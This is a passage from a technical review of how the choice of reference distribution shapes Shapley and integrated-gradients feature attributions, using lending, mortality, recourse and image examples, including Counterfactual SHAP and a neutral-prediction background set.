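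The raw attributions are hard to compare directly because the gap to explain is larger in the second comparison. The mean predicted risk is 0.14 for all applicants and 0.05 for accepted ones, so the gap grows from 0.14 to 0.23. Every attribution in the table rises, including the one for recently opened accounts, even though its share falls from about 77% to 50%. Reporting shares alongside the raw values makes this drop visible. Shares work well here because no attribution is negative. If one feature received 0.3 and another −0.2, their shares of the total would be 300% and −200%, which are hard to interpret.

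Proposition 1 explains why the three features received so little attribution in the first comparison. Merrick and Taly give the share of accepted applicants as 15% in one place and 20% in another, so at least 80% of the comparisons with "all applicants" are with other rejected applicants. The table implies that debt-to-income ratio, credit score and income have attributions close to zero in those comparisons. Either the rejected applicant resembles the other rejected applicants on these features, or the differences cancel out. These comparisons dilute the much smaller number with accepted applicants.

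This example covers only one applicant, whom Merrick and Taly chose because the rejection seemed counter-intuitive. They did not test whether borrowers understand or use the second explanation better. The example still shows that the choice between two reasonable groups can determine whether a feature appears in an explanation at all.

### The reasons that lenders must give

American lenders face a similar choice when they refuse credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to disclose the principal reasons. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official commentary on the rule, lenders don't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.

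Editions of the commentary up to 2025 describe two acceptable ways to select the reasons when a lender uses a credit scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Or it can use the average for all applicants.

In a scoring system that adds up the points for each factor, both methods amount to feature attribution. A factor's attribution is the applicant's points for it minus the reference group's average, so the largest shortfalls are the most negative attributions. The two methods differ only in the reference distribution, but this can lead them to produce different reasons.

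Suppose a rejected applicant earns 12 points for payment history and 20 for income. If all applicants average 25 and 28, the shortfalls are 13 and 8, and payment history is the main reason for the rejection. If applicants who barely passed average 16 and 30, the shortfalls are 4 and 10, and the main reason is income. The comparison with applicants who barely passed fits the question of what separated this applicant from acceptance, while the average for all applicants fits a more general question about where the applicant is weak.

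A model with interactions has no separate points for each factor. A lender could extend the same idea by calculating Shapley values against either group, but the answer would still depend on which group it used.

According to the CFPB's commentary, a creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant. A notice may list only "length of residence", without adding that the period was too short. The applicant then cannot tell whether the lender compared them with people who barely passed or with everyone who applied.

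### Comparing older men with older men

In a mortality study, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared a 74-year-old man first with the general population and then with older men. They argue that epidemiologists would be unlikely to make the first comparison, and they propose a way to find suitable groups automatically.

One way to choose reference inputs is to group people by a few features that they cannot change but that define meaningful groups. In one example, these features were age and sex. The groups are formed by k-means clustering, which divides the data into a set number of groups so that the members of each lie as close as possible to the group's average. With eight groups, one consisted of men aged 62 to 75. The reference inputs for explaining a person's prediction are the members of the group whose average is nearest to that person in age and sex.

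When the older men were compared with this group, their attributions for age centred on zero, sex no longer mattered, and the order of importance of the other features changed. Chen and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a man cannot lower his risk of death by changing his age or sex. They add that comparing similar people may produce fewer unrealistic composite inputs. The group boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, because two men a year apart in age can fall into different groups and be compared with different people.

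Chen and colleagues also tested the rankings by replacing the older men's feature values with the average for older men and checking how the predictions changed. One test began with the features that had the highest attributions, and the other with those that had the most negative. In both tests, attributions against the cluster identified influential features substantially better than attributions against the general population.

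That result is less surprising given that the test replaces each value with the average for older men, which favours attributions that used older men as the reference. Chen and colleagues designed the test to check whether attributions answer the question "relative to other older men", and it confirms that these do. It cannot show that this is a better question than the one about the general population.

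Whether grouping people by sex is better depends on the purpose. It guarantees that sex receives little or no attribution. This helps a doctor looking for risks that a patient can reduce, but it would be unsuitable for investigating whether a hiring model discriminates against women.

### Is the average prediction anyone's expectation?

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), by Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues, objects to reading Shapley attributions as contrastive. The attributions explain the gap between a prediction and the average prediction, so the foil appears to be the average. But people ask for explanations when an outcome differs from what they expected. The average may be an outcome that no case has, and then nobody who understood the model would have expected it.

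The hiring model, for example, scores every applicant either 0 or 1, and its mean score over all applicants is 0.5. "Why did he score 1 rather than 0.5?" is a strange question, because nobody can score 0.5.

With the marginal payoff, one can reply, by Proposition 1, that the foil is each actual applicant in turn and 0.5 is only the average of their scores. Kumar and colleagues accept that Merrick and Taly's approach allows this reading, but point out that someone must specify the reference distribution and that the approach still relies on composite inputs unlike anything in the training data.

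The reply also fits Kahneman and Miller's account, in which nobody needs to have predicted the alternative. But it does not make every average informative. The average over all applicants combines answers to many questions, including some the asker may not care about, such as how one hired man differs from another. Restricting the reference group removes those comparisons.

Kumar and colleagues' second objection concerns how people select among causes. They discuss a beetle whose wings grow unusually long at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. They argue that the temperature is a better explanation than the mutation for why this beetle has long wings and another has normal ones, because long wings require such a temperature, while either mutation could have taken the other's place. The Shapley value instead divides the credit between the temperature and the mutation.

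A more specific foil answers part of this. Suppose a beetle has one of the mutations and was reared at such a temperature. If we compare it with a beetle that has neither mutation and was reared at another temperature, the mutation and the temperature receive 0.5 each. If the second beetle has the same mutation instead, the temperature receives the full attribution. But the even split in the first comparison does not show that the other mutation would have had the same effect. Someone who needs to know which conditions were indispensable has to ask that separately.

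### Who chooses the foil

Whoever chooses the reference group can steer the explanation. The employer in the hiring example could compare every man it hires with the men it rejected. Each explanation would correctly give "male" an attribution of zero, even though the model never hires a woman. Someone who controls the background data could also alter it to make a feature look less important.

A fixed default does not remove the problem, because whoever set it also chose a question, without knowing what the user would ask. In the Lending Club case, the comparison with all applicants reduced the attributions of three features to zero, although no one intended to hide them.

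The better remedy is to state the reference along with the attributions. A useful statement includes the population and period, the rule for including cases, and how the explainer weighted or sampled them. If the employer had written "compared with the men we rejected", an attentive reader could see that "male" had to receive an attribution of zero and ask for a comparison with women instead.

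## Comparing a case with similar cases that had the other outcome

A rejected applicant who learns the reasons for a decision often also wants to know what to change. Researchers use the word "recourse" for changes that could get a person a different decision from the model. Ordinary attributions are an unreliable guide to recourse. Even if an attribution shows that an applicant's debts raised the estimated risk, paying off some of them may not change the decision. One proposed remedy is to compare each case with similar cases that had the other outcome.

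### Why the sign of an attribution is poor advice

Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, give an example in which a lower score is better, as with an insurer's estimate of accident costs. The model is $g(x) = x_1 - x_2^2$, and a customer has $x_1 = 16$ and $x_2 = 4$. The two features contribute separately, so the second feature's attribution is its own term minus the average of that term over the reference inputs $R$:

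$$\phi_2 = -4^2 - \mathbb{E}[-R_2^2] = \mathbb{E}[R_2^2] - 16 .$$

If the reference values are uniform between 2 and 5, their mean square is 13 and the attribution is −3. If they are uniform between 2 and 8, the mean square is 28 and the attribution is +12. The model's slope at $x_2 = 4$ is −8 whichever reference the insurer uses, so the customer can lower the score by increasing the second feature. The sign of the attribution shows only whether a value of 4 gives a lower or higher score than the reference values do on average.

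*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Suppose someone uses a feature's SHAP attribution to tell whether the model's output rises or falls as that feature increases near the explained input. For any rule they use, the worst-case chance of recognising a rising model and the worst-case chance of recognising a falling one add up to at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves. The proof changes the model far from the explained input, where some of the reference inputs lie, to give the attribution any desired value. The model's behaviour near the explained input stays the same, so a rising model and a falling model can have equal attributions.

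The theorem concerns the worst case over a rich class of models, but Bilodeau and colleagues found similar results in practice. For neural networks trained on real data, SHAP was close to random guessing in identifying which direction of change would raise the output. On simple tabular data, the model's slope at the input could do better.

In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) took the four features with the highest SHAP attributions for each person a lending model refused, and checked whether a feasible change to any one of them would lead to approval. In one of their datasets, HELOC, which covers applications for home equity credit, no such change would lead to approval for 77.3% of refused applicants under logistic regression, or for 82.3% under XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

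These figures are only partly due to SHAP. Under the logistic regression, 41.0% of refused applicants had a feature that would change the decision if changed alone. The rest had to change several features at once or had no way to change the decision. SHAP's four features included such a feature for 22.7% of refused applicants, a little over half of those who had one.

### How Counterfactual SHAP works

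Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, tailor the reference distribution to each case and add a direction of change. The method's name comes from counterfactual explanations, which show a person an input close to their own that gets the other prediction. Suppose a model outputs a risk score and rejects everyone above a threshold. For a rejected applicant $x$, Counterfactual SHAP has four steps:

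1. Convert each feature value to its quantile, the share of training cases with a value no higher, so that all features are on the same scale.
2. Among the training cases that the model accepts, find the 100 nearest to $x$, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute differences in quantiles.
3. Use these 100 cases, equally weighted, as the reference distribution and compute the marginal Shapley values.
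4. For each feature, report whether the mean of the 100 cases is above or below the applicant's value: $\tau_i = \operatorname{sign}(\mathbb{E}[R_i] - x_i)$.

If income has a positive attribution and an upward direction, the applicant's income raised the risk score compared with similar accepted applicants, who earn more on average. By Proposition 1, the attribution is the average of 100 one-to-one comparisons with those applicants.

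Albini and colleagues contrast this with three references that are the same for every applicant: all the training cases, those whose actual outcome was different, and those whose predicted outcome was different. Merrick and Taly's comparison with accepted Lending Club borrowers used a shared reference based on predictions. This shows how a rejected applicant differs from accepted applicants in general, many of whom may have very different finances. Counterfactual SHAP addresses why the model rejected this applicant when it accepted similar ones.

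A made-up linear model shows how much this can matter. The risk score is 0.02 times debts minus 0.01 times income, both in thousands of dollars, and the model rejects applicants who score above −0.1. An applicant who earns $40,000 and owes $30,000 scores 0.2, so the model rejects them.

| Reference group | Mean income | Mean debts | Attribution of income | Attribution of debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
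| All accepted applicants | 80 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Nearest accepted applicants | 42 | 15 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

Debts account for half of the total in the first comparison and 94% in the second. The second result is a fair answer to why the model accepted the applicant's closest peers, who earn about the same but owe half as much. It is less complete as advice, because the applicant could gain acceptance either by owing $15,000 less or by earning $30,000 more. An extra $1,000 of income lowers the score by 0.01 whatever the reference. Income receives little attribution in the second comparison only because the nearest accepted applicants earn about as much as the applicant.

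The total in the second comparison, 0.32, is close to the 0.3 by which the applicant's score exceeds the threshold. Albini and colleagues also tested a version that moves each neighbour to the decision boundary. This brings the total closer to the gap between the score and the threshold, and resembles choosing references at a particular prediction level. It performed almost the same.

### Scoring the advice with simulated users

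Albini and colleagues call their measure of success counterfactual-ability. It captures how cheaply a user could reverse a decision by following the explanation, under several assumptions about what the user does. The simulated user changes only the $k$ features with the largest positive attributions, moves each in the reported direction, and divides the effort between them in fixed proportions. If $Q_i$ is the quantile of feature $i$, the new input $x'$ satisfies

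$$Q_i(x') = Q_i(x) + \lambda\, w_i\, \tau_i$$

for those features, and the others stay as they were. Here $\lambda$ is the total effort and $w_i$ is the weight on feature $i$. In the main experiment the weights are random, because nobody knows which changes a user would find easiest, but every method gets the same weights. In a variant they are proportional to the attributions. The user increases $\lambda$ until the model accepts, and the cost is the sum of the shifts in quantiles. Counterfactual-ability is the negative of that cost, or minus infinity if the model never accepts.

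The experiments used XGBoost models for HELOC, Lending Club loans and a wine-quality dataset, which has no applicants but also tests the geometry. Albini and colleagues drew up to 4,000 rejected test cases from each dataset. HELOC and wine supplied fewer because their whole test sets contain 2,962 and 1,470 cases. The improvement score is the percentage of cases in which Counterfactual SHAP gave the easier route minus the percentage in which it gave the harder one. The table compares Counterfactual SHAP with the strongest shared reference, all training cases with the other prediction.

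| Features the user may change | HELOC | Lending Club | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −7.8 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 15.3 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 17.1 | 9.7 |

Most of these gains are modest. If there were no ties, a score of 6.4 would mean that Counterfactual SHAP led to the easier change in 53.2% of cases. Albini and colleagues conclude that their method beats the shared references on all three datasets, but this does not hold when the user may change only one feature. The score of −1.0 on HELOC could be sampling noise, but the score of −7.8 on Lending Club, from 4,000 cases, is too large to be noise. These results therefore don't clearly support using the method to name the single best feature to change.

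An easy change is of little use if it leads to an unrealistic combination of features. Albini and colleagues therefore also measured plausibility, based on the average distance from the simulated user's new input to its five nearest neighbours in the data. Counterfactual SHAP led to more plausible inputs than the shared references on all three datasets, including under different assumptions about effort and cost. Counterfactual SHAP took less than 3 milliseconds per explanation, about as long as SHAP with 100 cases from a shared reference.

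The number of neighbours matters more than these averages suggest. With three changeable features, the improvement scores against the same shared reference were:

| Number of neighbours | HELOC | Lending Club | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −18.1 | −5.0 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 17.8 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.8 | −26.6 |

A single neighbour can differ from the applicant in ways that have little to do with the decision. With 1,000 neighbours, the reference distribution approaches the shared one, so the two methods should give similar advice and the score should approach zero. The score does approach zero on HELOC and Lending Club, but it drops far below zero on wine.

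The directions of change are a likely cause. With the shared references, Albini and colleagues gave each feature the same direction for everyone, based on its correlation with the outcome in the training data. With Counterfactual SHAP, the directions pointed from each case towards the mean of its neighbours. Because the experiment changed both the reference and the directions, we cannot tell how much of any gain came from the reference. Giving both methods the same directions would separate the two effects.

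### What the simulation leaves out

The measure also favours Counterfactual SHAP, because the method searches for accepted cases that are near in quantiles, and the main experiment uses the same distance to define how hard a change is for the user. The simulated user also always follows the reported directions. Albini and colleagues acknowledge that predicting how people will use an explanation is very hard, and present their assumptions as one reasonable choice.

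One of those assumptions is that changing a feature has no side effects. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that advises a rejected applicant, aged 32, to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to do this by earning and saving $5,000 more per year, so she will be 34 with a higher income when she reapplies. She assumes that being older and earning more won't hurt her chances, and that saving more than $14,000 would work too, but either assumption can be false when the model is complex.

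Günther and colleagues propose that lenders state the conditions under which their advice holds. For one model trained on German credit data, the advice to build up savings of 100 marks works only as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Counterfactual SHAP does not provide such conditions. It compares the applicant with neighbours who already have certain combinations of features, and data on these people do not show what would happen if the applicant tried to acquire one of those features.

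Real models can behave erratically even without side effects. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant who was using 99% of their available credit. An XGBoost model would approve this person if that share fell below 50.4%, or if it landed between 65.1% and 67.7%. Suppose half of the applicant's accepted neighbours used 66% and half used 44%. The applicant would be right to lower their share, but the model would still reject them at the neighbours' mean of 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of $4,100, could gain approval only by earning at least $581 less.

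The method also returns 100 neighbours however distant they are, and weights them equally. An applicant with an unusual history may have few similar accepted applicants, and the explanation then compares them with dissimilar people, which the method was meant to avoid. The Lending Club experiments made this worse by searching only a random sample of 10,000 of the 961,326 training cases. Reporting the distances to the neighbours would let readers see when the neighbours are not very similar to the applicant.

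Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not directly settle whether nearby references make the sign informative. It requires some of the reference distribution to lie outside the neighbourhood of interest, which will often be true of a group of 100 neighbours. But it assumes that the reference distribution is fixed before the model is varied, whereas Counterfactual SHAP uses the model to select the references. The theorem also does not cover the information provided by the added direction.

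### Better counterfactuals and better matches

Real neighbours usually differ from the applicant on many features, including some that don't affect the decision. The Shapley calculation helps to filter these out. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows this by comparing it with counting which features differ. In the paper's example, the explained case has six yes/no features, all equal to 1. The model rejects a case if feature 1 is 1 and either feature 2 is 1 or features 3 and 4 are both 1. The reference input has 0 for the first five features.

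Counting gives each of those five features a share of 1/5. Shapley values for the yes/no decision give 7/12 to feature 1, 3/12 to feature 2, 1/12 each to features 3 and 4, and nothing to feature 5, which the model ignores. The two methods agree if restoring any one or more of the changed features to their original values brings back the rejection, because every changed feature is then necessary for acceptance and, by symmetry, all receive equal shares. The experiments again used 100 neighbours and simulated users.

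*Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024) focuses on which references belong to which case. The method starts with a group of cases and a group of counterfactuals from any existing method. It then uses optimal transport, a technique for moving one distribution onto another, to match the two groups with the smallest possible average squared distance between matched inputs. Each case's matches become its reference distribution. The attributions indicate which features to change, and the matched counterfactuals supply the new values.

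On German credit data with nine features, this approach achieved 80% of the desired change in the model's outputs by altering an average of 1.7 features. The average rose to 5.3 features when the attributions used the training data as the reference but the new values still came from the matched counterfactuals. Only the reference for the attributions differed, so this comparison is cleaner evidence for tailored references than the tests of Counterfactual SHAP. Across four datasets, the matched version achieved the full change with 26–45% as many alterations as the original counterfactuals.

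The matching is computed for the whole group at once, which is a drawback for individual explanations because an applicant's references, and hence their attributions, can depend on who else is in the group. You et al. also warn against reading the attributions as causal effects. Their tests measured changes in model outputs, not what people managed to do.

### Do people prefer the nearest option?

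Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) tested part of this approach with people in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*. They asked participants to imagine that a lender had refused them a loan and to choose between two sets of changes that would reverse the decision. In a pilot with 20 people, participants chose the set closer to the original application in about 64% of cases. The other set was better according to the researchers' weights for how difficult each feature was to change, but participants often disagreed with those weights.

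In the main study, 41 people first made 25 choices, from which the researchers estimated how hard each person found it to change each feature. In a second session, participants chose between an option that was easier for them by those estimates and one that was closer by the standard measure. They chose the easier one 80.2% of the time. Many also had limits beyond which they rejected a change. One participant, for example, could not see their income rising by more than 20% without a new job.

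These results are evidence against treating a given shift in quantiles as equally difficult for every feature, as Counterfactual SHAP's neighbour search does. A lender could weight the distances by how hard the applicant finds it to change each feature before finding the neighbours, or even choose the references by what the applicant values. However, the participants made hypothetical choices between recommended changes and saw no attributions.

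In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, a 2025 study, participants judged loan applications with help from an AI system and understood counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones. This offers some support for keeping the attribution format, but the participants acted as lenders and had no decision of their own to reverse. Neither study compared attributions computed against nearby cases with those computed against a shared reference, so the advantage of Counterfactual SHAP for actual applicants remains untested.

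A lender can also give recourse advice without inferring it from attributions. Vo and colleagues recommend telling the person a specific change to make and the score the model would then assign. Someone who accepts only if the better score is worth the effort cannot end up worse off, provided that the model stays the same and the change doesn't affect other features. Cheon and colleagues instead calculate the share of feasible changes to each feature that would lead to approval. Both approaches test the advice by running the model on the changed inputs before anyone acts on it.

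## Comparing a prediction with a neutral prediction

Counterfactual SHAP gives each case its own reference inputs. Other researchers have looked for a neutral reference, one that represents having no particular information about a case. Early candidates were inputs that look empty, such as a black image. Later proposals instead use inputs for which the model's prediction is neutral.

### Zero, black images and averages

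Much of this search concerned integrated gradients, a method for explaining neural networks that needs a reference input $r$, as a single-reference game does. It follows a straight line from $r$ to the explained input $x$ and accumulates the model's slope along the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(r + \alpha(x - r))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

As in that game, the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(r)$, and a feature with the same value in both inputs receives zero.

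Many implementations use zero for every feature of $r$. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give the example of blood sugar in a medical model. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, so it is hardly neutral, and if a patient had that value, it would receive no attribution. Dark pixels received so little attribution with the all-black reference image mentioned earlier for the same reason.

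The alternatives that Sturmfels and colleagues considered also have flaws. The image that differs most from $x$ in its pixel values still contains a lot of information about $x$. A blurred copy of $x$ favours fine detail, because blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. Random noise matches some pixels by chance, although averaging over many noise images or training images reduces this effect. They compared the options by replacing the pixels with the highest attributions and measuring how far the model's score for the correct class fell, but did not find a best choice. The blurred reference did especially well when the test also replaced pixels with blurred ones, so the result depended partly on the test.

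The ranking of references also depends on the attribution method. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three references on 500 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It uses ordinary integrated gradients and two variants that take different paths from $r$ to $x$. The score measures how the model's output responds to inserting and deleting pixels in order of attribution, and a higher score is better.

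| Method | Zero image | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Each method scores highest with a different reference. For ordinary integrated gradients, replacing the zero image with a blurred copy nearly doubles the score.

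The average input seems a more natural neutral point, but it may be impossible, like the applicant who is 0.9 male. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises the same concern about the average state of a physical system. Many analysts use the average without noticing when they set the baseline to zero, because zero is the average of standardised features.

The average input also need not produce the average prediction. The two agree for a linear model, but a model that squares a feature shows how they come apart:

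$$\mathbb{E}[X^2] = (\mathbb{E}[X])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(X).$$

If a model's prediction is the square of a feature, its average prediction over the population exceeds its prediction for the average input by the feature's variance. Attributions measured against the average input therefore have a different sum from those measured against the whole population, and using more data does not remove the difference.

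### When zero is physically impossible

Setting a feature to zero can change the problem that a physical model is solving. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) explains neural networks that predict how physical quantities such as heat or fluid pressure behave across a region, with the cells of a grid as the features. In a model of heat, zero means no heat. But when the model predicts how fluid seeps through porous rock, the input is the rock's permeability, so removing a cell by setting it to zero blocks the flow through that cell.

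Stiller and colleagues compared zero and the average value of each sample as reference values. For the rock model with 1,024 cells, using zero concentrated the attributions in the cells around the explained location, which control the flow into it. Using the average, the whole region contributed. The median correlation between the two sets of attributions was −0.24. In a second model, of a substance that spreads through a material and sticks to it, the correlation was −0.02.

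The usual quality measure barely reflected this disagreement. It measures how closely the attributions summed over a coalition match that coalition's payoff, and a perfect score is 1. On the rock model, Stiller and colleagues' method scored 0.950 with zero as the reference and 0.985 with the average. Each test calculated the payoffs with the same reference as the attributions, so it could show that both calculations were accurate but not which reference to prefer. Stiller and colleagues advise reporting the reference with every attribution and using an average where zero is not a physically valid value.

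### A point on the decision boundary

Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, define neutrality by how someone uses the model. If a lender rejects applicants whose predicted risk is above 0.5 and accepts those below, 0.5 is the neutral value, because a prediction of 0.5 gives the lender no reason to prefer accepting or rejecting. The reference input should lie on the decision boundary, where the model's output equals this value.

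Many inputs usually produce the neutral value, so Izzo and colleagues add a condition meant to treat the features fairly. For a network with a single layer, they choose a number $p$ between 0 and 1, then set each feature that raises the output to its $p$ quantile and each feature that lowers the output to its $1-p$ quantile. With $p = 0.6$, for example, the reference applicant has debts at the 60th percentile and income at the 40th. As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises continuously from its lowest value to its highest, so it must pass through the neutral value at some $p$, which a search can find.

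Networks with more layers have no such simple ordering. Izzo and colleagues treat each unit as a small single-layer network and work backwards from the output, which yields many reference inputs instead of one. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

The method was tested on 100 synthetic datasets and on data about credit card defaults. As features were replaced with reference values, only the neutral reference made the model's confidence fall steadily to zero in every dataset. With that reference, confidence has to end at zero because the fully replaced input is chosen to lie on the decision boundary. A more independent test retrained the model after replacing the highest-ranked features. In that test, the data distribution was the best reference for the synthetic data, and the neutral reference was best for the credit data.

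Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to integrated gradients in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*. They recommend using the boundary point closest to the explained input as the baseline, if it lies within the range of the data. In their synthetic examples, this point gave only positive attributions, while a boundary point further away gave some negative ones.

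A linear model shows what this rule costs. Suppose the score is $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and the boundary is at zero. The line from $x$ to the nearest boundary point runs in the direction of the weights $w$, so the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = f(x)\,\frac{w_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2} .$$

Each feature's share of the total is then the same for every case. An applicant with huge debts and an ordinary income gets the same percentages as one with ordinary debts and a tiny income. The attributions all have the same sign because the rule discards information about what is unusual in each case.

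### A set of neutral cases

Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, a single-author working paper dated 13 July, keeps the idea of a neutral prediction but replaces the single point with a group of real cases. The neutral value is the model's average prediction, $f_0 = \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, and the reference distribution contains only the cases that receive it:

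$$Q_N = P(X \mid f(X) = f_0).$$

With continuous features, hardly any case has a prediction of exactly $f_0$. The definition therefore takes a band of predictions around $f_0$ and lets its width shrink to zero. A finite dataset needs a band of some width, which Hentschel constructs as follows when the model outputs a single number:

1. Calculate the gap $r_i = f(x_i) - f_0$ for every case in the data, and sort the cases by it.
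2. Start with the $m$ cases whose gaps are closest to zero.
3. Slide this window of $m$ cases up or down the sorted list, and stop where the mean gap is closest to zero.
4. Give these $m$ cases to SHAP as background data, all with the same weight.

Suppose a model of bicycle rentals makes six predictions: 50, 70, 80, 90, 140 and 170. Their average is 100. The three predictions closest to it are 70, 80 and 90, but their mean is only 80. Moving this window of three up one place gives 80, 90 and 140, whose mean is about 103. Moving it up again raises the mean to about 133, so the algorithm keeps the second window. That window includes 140, which is 40 rentals from the average, because doing so brings the mean closer to 100.

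The method leaves the Shapley calculation unchanged and works with existing software. All the reference inputs are real, although the composite inputs may still be unrealistic. Hentschel contrasts this with Counterfactual SHAP, which he describes as generating artificial cases near the decision boundary. That description fits only a variant of Counterfactual SHAP, since the main version that Albini and colleagues tested uses real training cases.

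The proposal also addresses part of Kumar and colleagues' objection that the average may be an outcome no case has. Comparing a prediction with all cases mixes cases whose predictions are far above the average with others far below it. Every case in the neutral set has a prediction close to the average.

### A regression with a known answer

Hentschel illustrates the method with the model

$$f(x) = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2 ,$$

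where the two features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average input, (0, 0), has a prediction of 1. The average prediction is 2, because the variance of $x_1$ adds 1.

The two features do not interact, so each attribution is the feature's own term minus the average of that term over the reference distribution $Q$:

$$\phi_1 = (x_1 - 1)^2 - \mathbb{E}_Q[(X_1 - 1)^2], \qquad \phi_2 = x_2 - \mathbb{E}_Q[X_2].$$

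The input (3, 0) has a prediction of 4. In the full population, the two averages are 2 and 0, so the attributions are (2, 0). In Hentschel's neutral set of 101 cases, the averages are about 1.44 and 0.56, so the attributions are (2.56, −0.56). Both pairs of attributions sum to 2.

A single neutral point can also give this total. Setting both features to the same quantile, as Izzo and colleagues do, produces two such points, (1.62, 1.62) and (−0.62, −0.62). Hentschel's companion paper, *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (2026), instead suggests the neutral point closest to the average input when an analyst must show a single reference. Here that point is about (−0.37, 0.13).

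| Reference | Mean reference prediction | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average input (0, 0) | 1 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3 |
| Neutral point (1.62, 1.62) | 2 | 3.62 | −1.62 | 2 |
| Neutral point (−0.62, −0.62) | 2 | 1.38 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Neutral point closest to the average input | 2 | 2.13 | −0.13 | 2 |
| Full population | 2 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2 |
| Hentschel's 101 neutral cases | 2 | 2.56 | −0.56 | 2 |

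Hentschel criticises the use of a single neutral point because it may lie far from most of the data, and gives (1.62, 1.62) as an example. The other equal-quantile point is much more typical and would have made a fairer comparison. Still, even the sign of $x_2$'s attribution depends on which of the two points the analyst picks, and this supports his broader argument against relying on one point.

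The full population and the neutral set have the same average prediction, so the sum of the attributions is no reason to prefer either. Only a finite random sample has a different average. In Hentschel's example, one sample of 100 cases had an average prediction of 2.17, which would make the attributions for (3, 0) sum to 1.83.

### An average value with a nonzero attribution

The explained input has $x_2 = 0$, exactly the population average, but the feature gets an attribution of −0.56 relative to the neutral set because the method selects cases with an average prediction. When $x_1$ is near its average of 0, the first term is about 1, so the prediction reaches the average of 2 only if $x_2$ is about 1. The selected cases therefore tend to have an above-average $x_2$, and 0 is low compared with them.

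The negative attribution is correct for the question "why did this case score 4, when those cases scored 2?". But a reader who sees −0.56 could easily conclude that the case has an unusually low $x_2$. Someone who wants to know what is unusual about a case should compare it with the full population.

Selecting reference cases by their output also makes a feature's attribution depend on how the model uses the other features, even when the features do not interact. If the model were $f(x) = x_2$, the neutral cases would have $x_2 = 0$, and the attribution of $x_2$ would be zero. Adding the term for $x_1$ changes which cases are neutral, which changes the attribution of $x_2$. A feature that the model ignores still receives zero, because Proposition 2 holds for every reference distribution.

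### Neutrality and stability on handwritten digits

Hentschel's second example uses 1,797 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A neural network trained on 70% of them classified 98.15% of the rest correctly. The network gives each image ten scores, one per digit, and Hentschel subtracts the mean of the ten from each score. The neutral prediction is the average list of ten scores. He measures how far each reference's mean prediction is from the neutral prediction, adjusting for how much the scores vary.

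| Reference | Number of images | Distance from the neutral prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 1 | 2.13 |
| Average image | 1 | 0.83 |
| Random training images | 100 | 0.27 |
| Simulated neutral images | 100 | 0.28 |
| Hentschel's neutral set | 100 | 0.16 |

The distance for the neutral set is 40% smaller than for the random sample. The algorithm minimises this distance, so the result confirms that it works as intended, but doesn't show that the neutral set gives better explanations. A larger random sample would also reduce the distance, which is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so about 280 random images should match the neutral set. If the analyst calculates the neutral prediction from the training images, using all 1,257 of them as the reference makes the distance zero, but takes more computation.

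Hentschel also drew 1,000 random backgrounds of 100 images, keeping the network and the explained images the same. The attributions differed between backgrounds by about 10% of their typical size. Their rank correlation averaged 0.96, and the attributions from two backgrounds shared about 92% of their ten most important pixels. The neutral set did not vary, because the algorithm always selects the same images from the same data.

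This is useful when two analysts need to reproduce each other's results. However, the black image is equally stable and is the least neutral reference in the table. As Hentschel acknowledges, the result is fixed only for a given dataset and trained model. In the regression example, the exact neutral distribution has an average $x_2$ of about 0.45, which would give the input (3, 0) attributions of (2.45, −0.45). His 101 cases gave (2.56, −0.56). The average $x_2$ of 101 cases from another dataset would typically vary by about 0.1, and repeating the analysis on the same data does not reveal this uncertainty.

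### When no case is near the average

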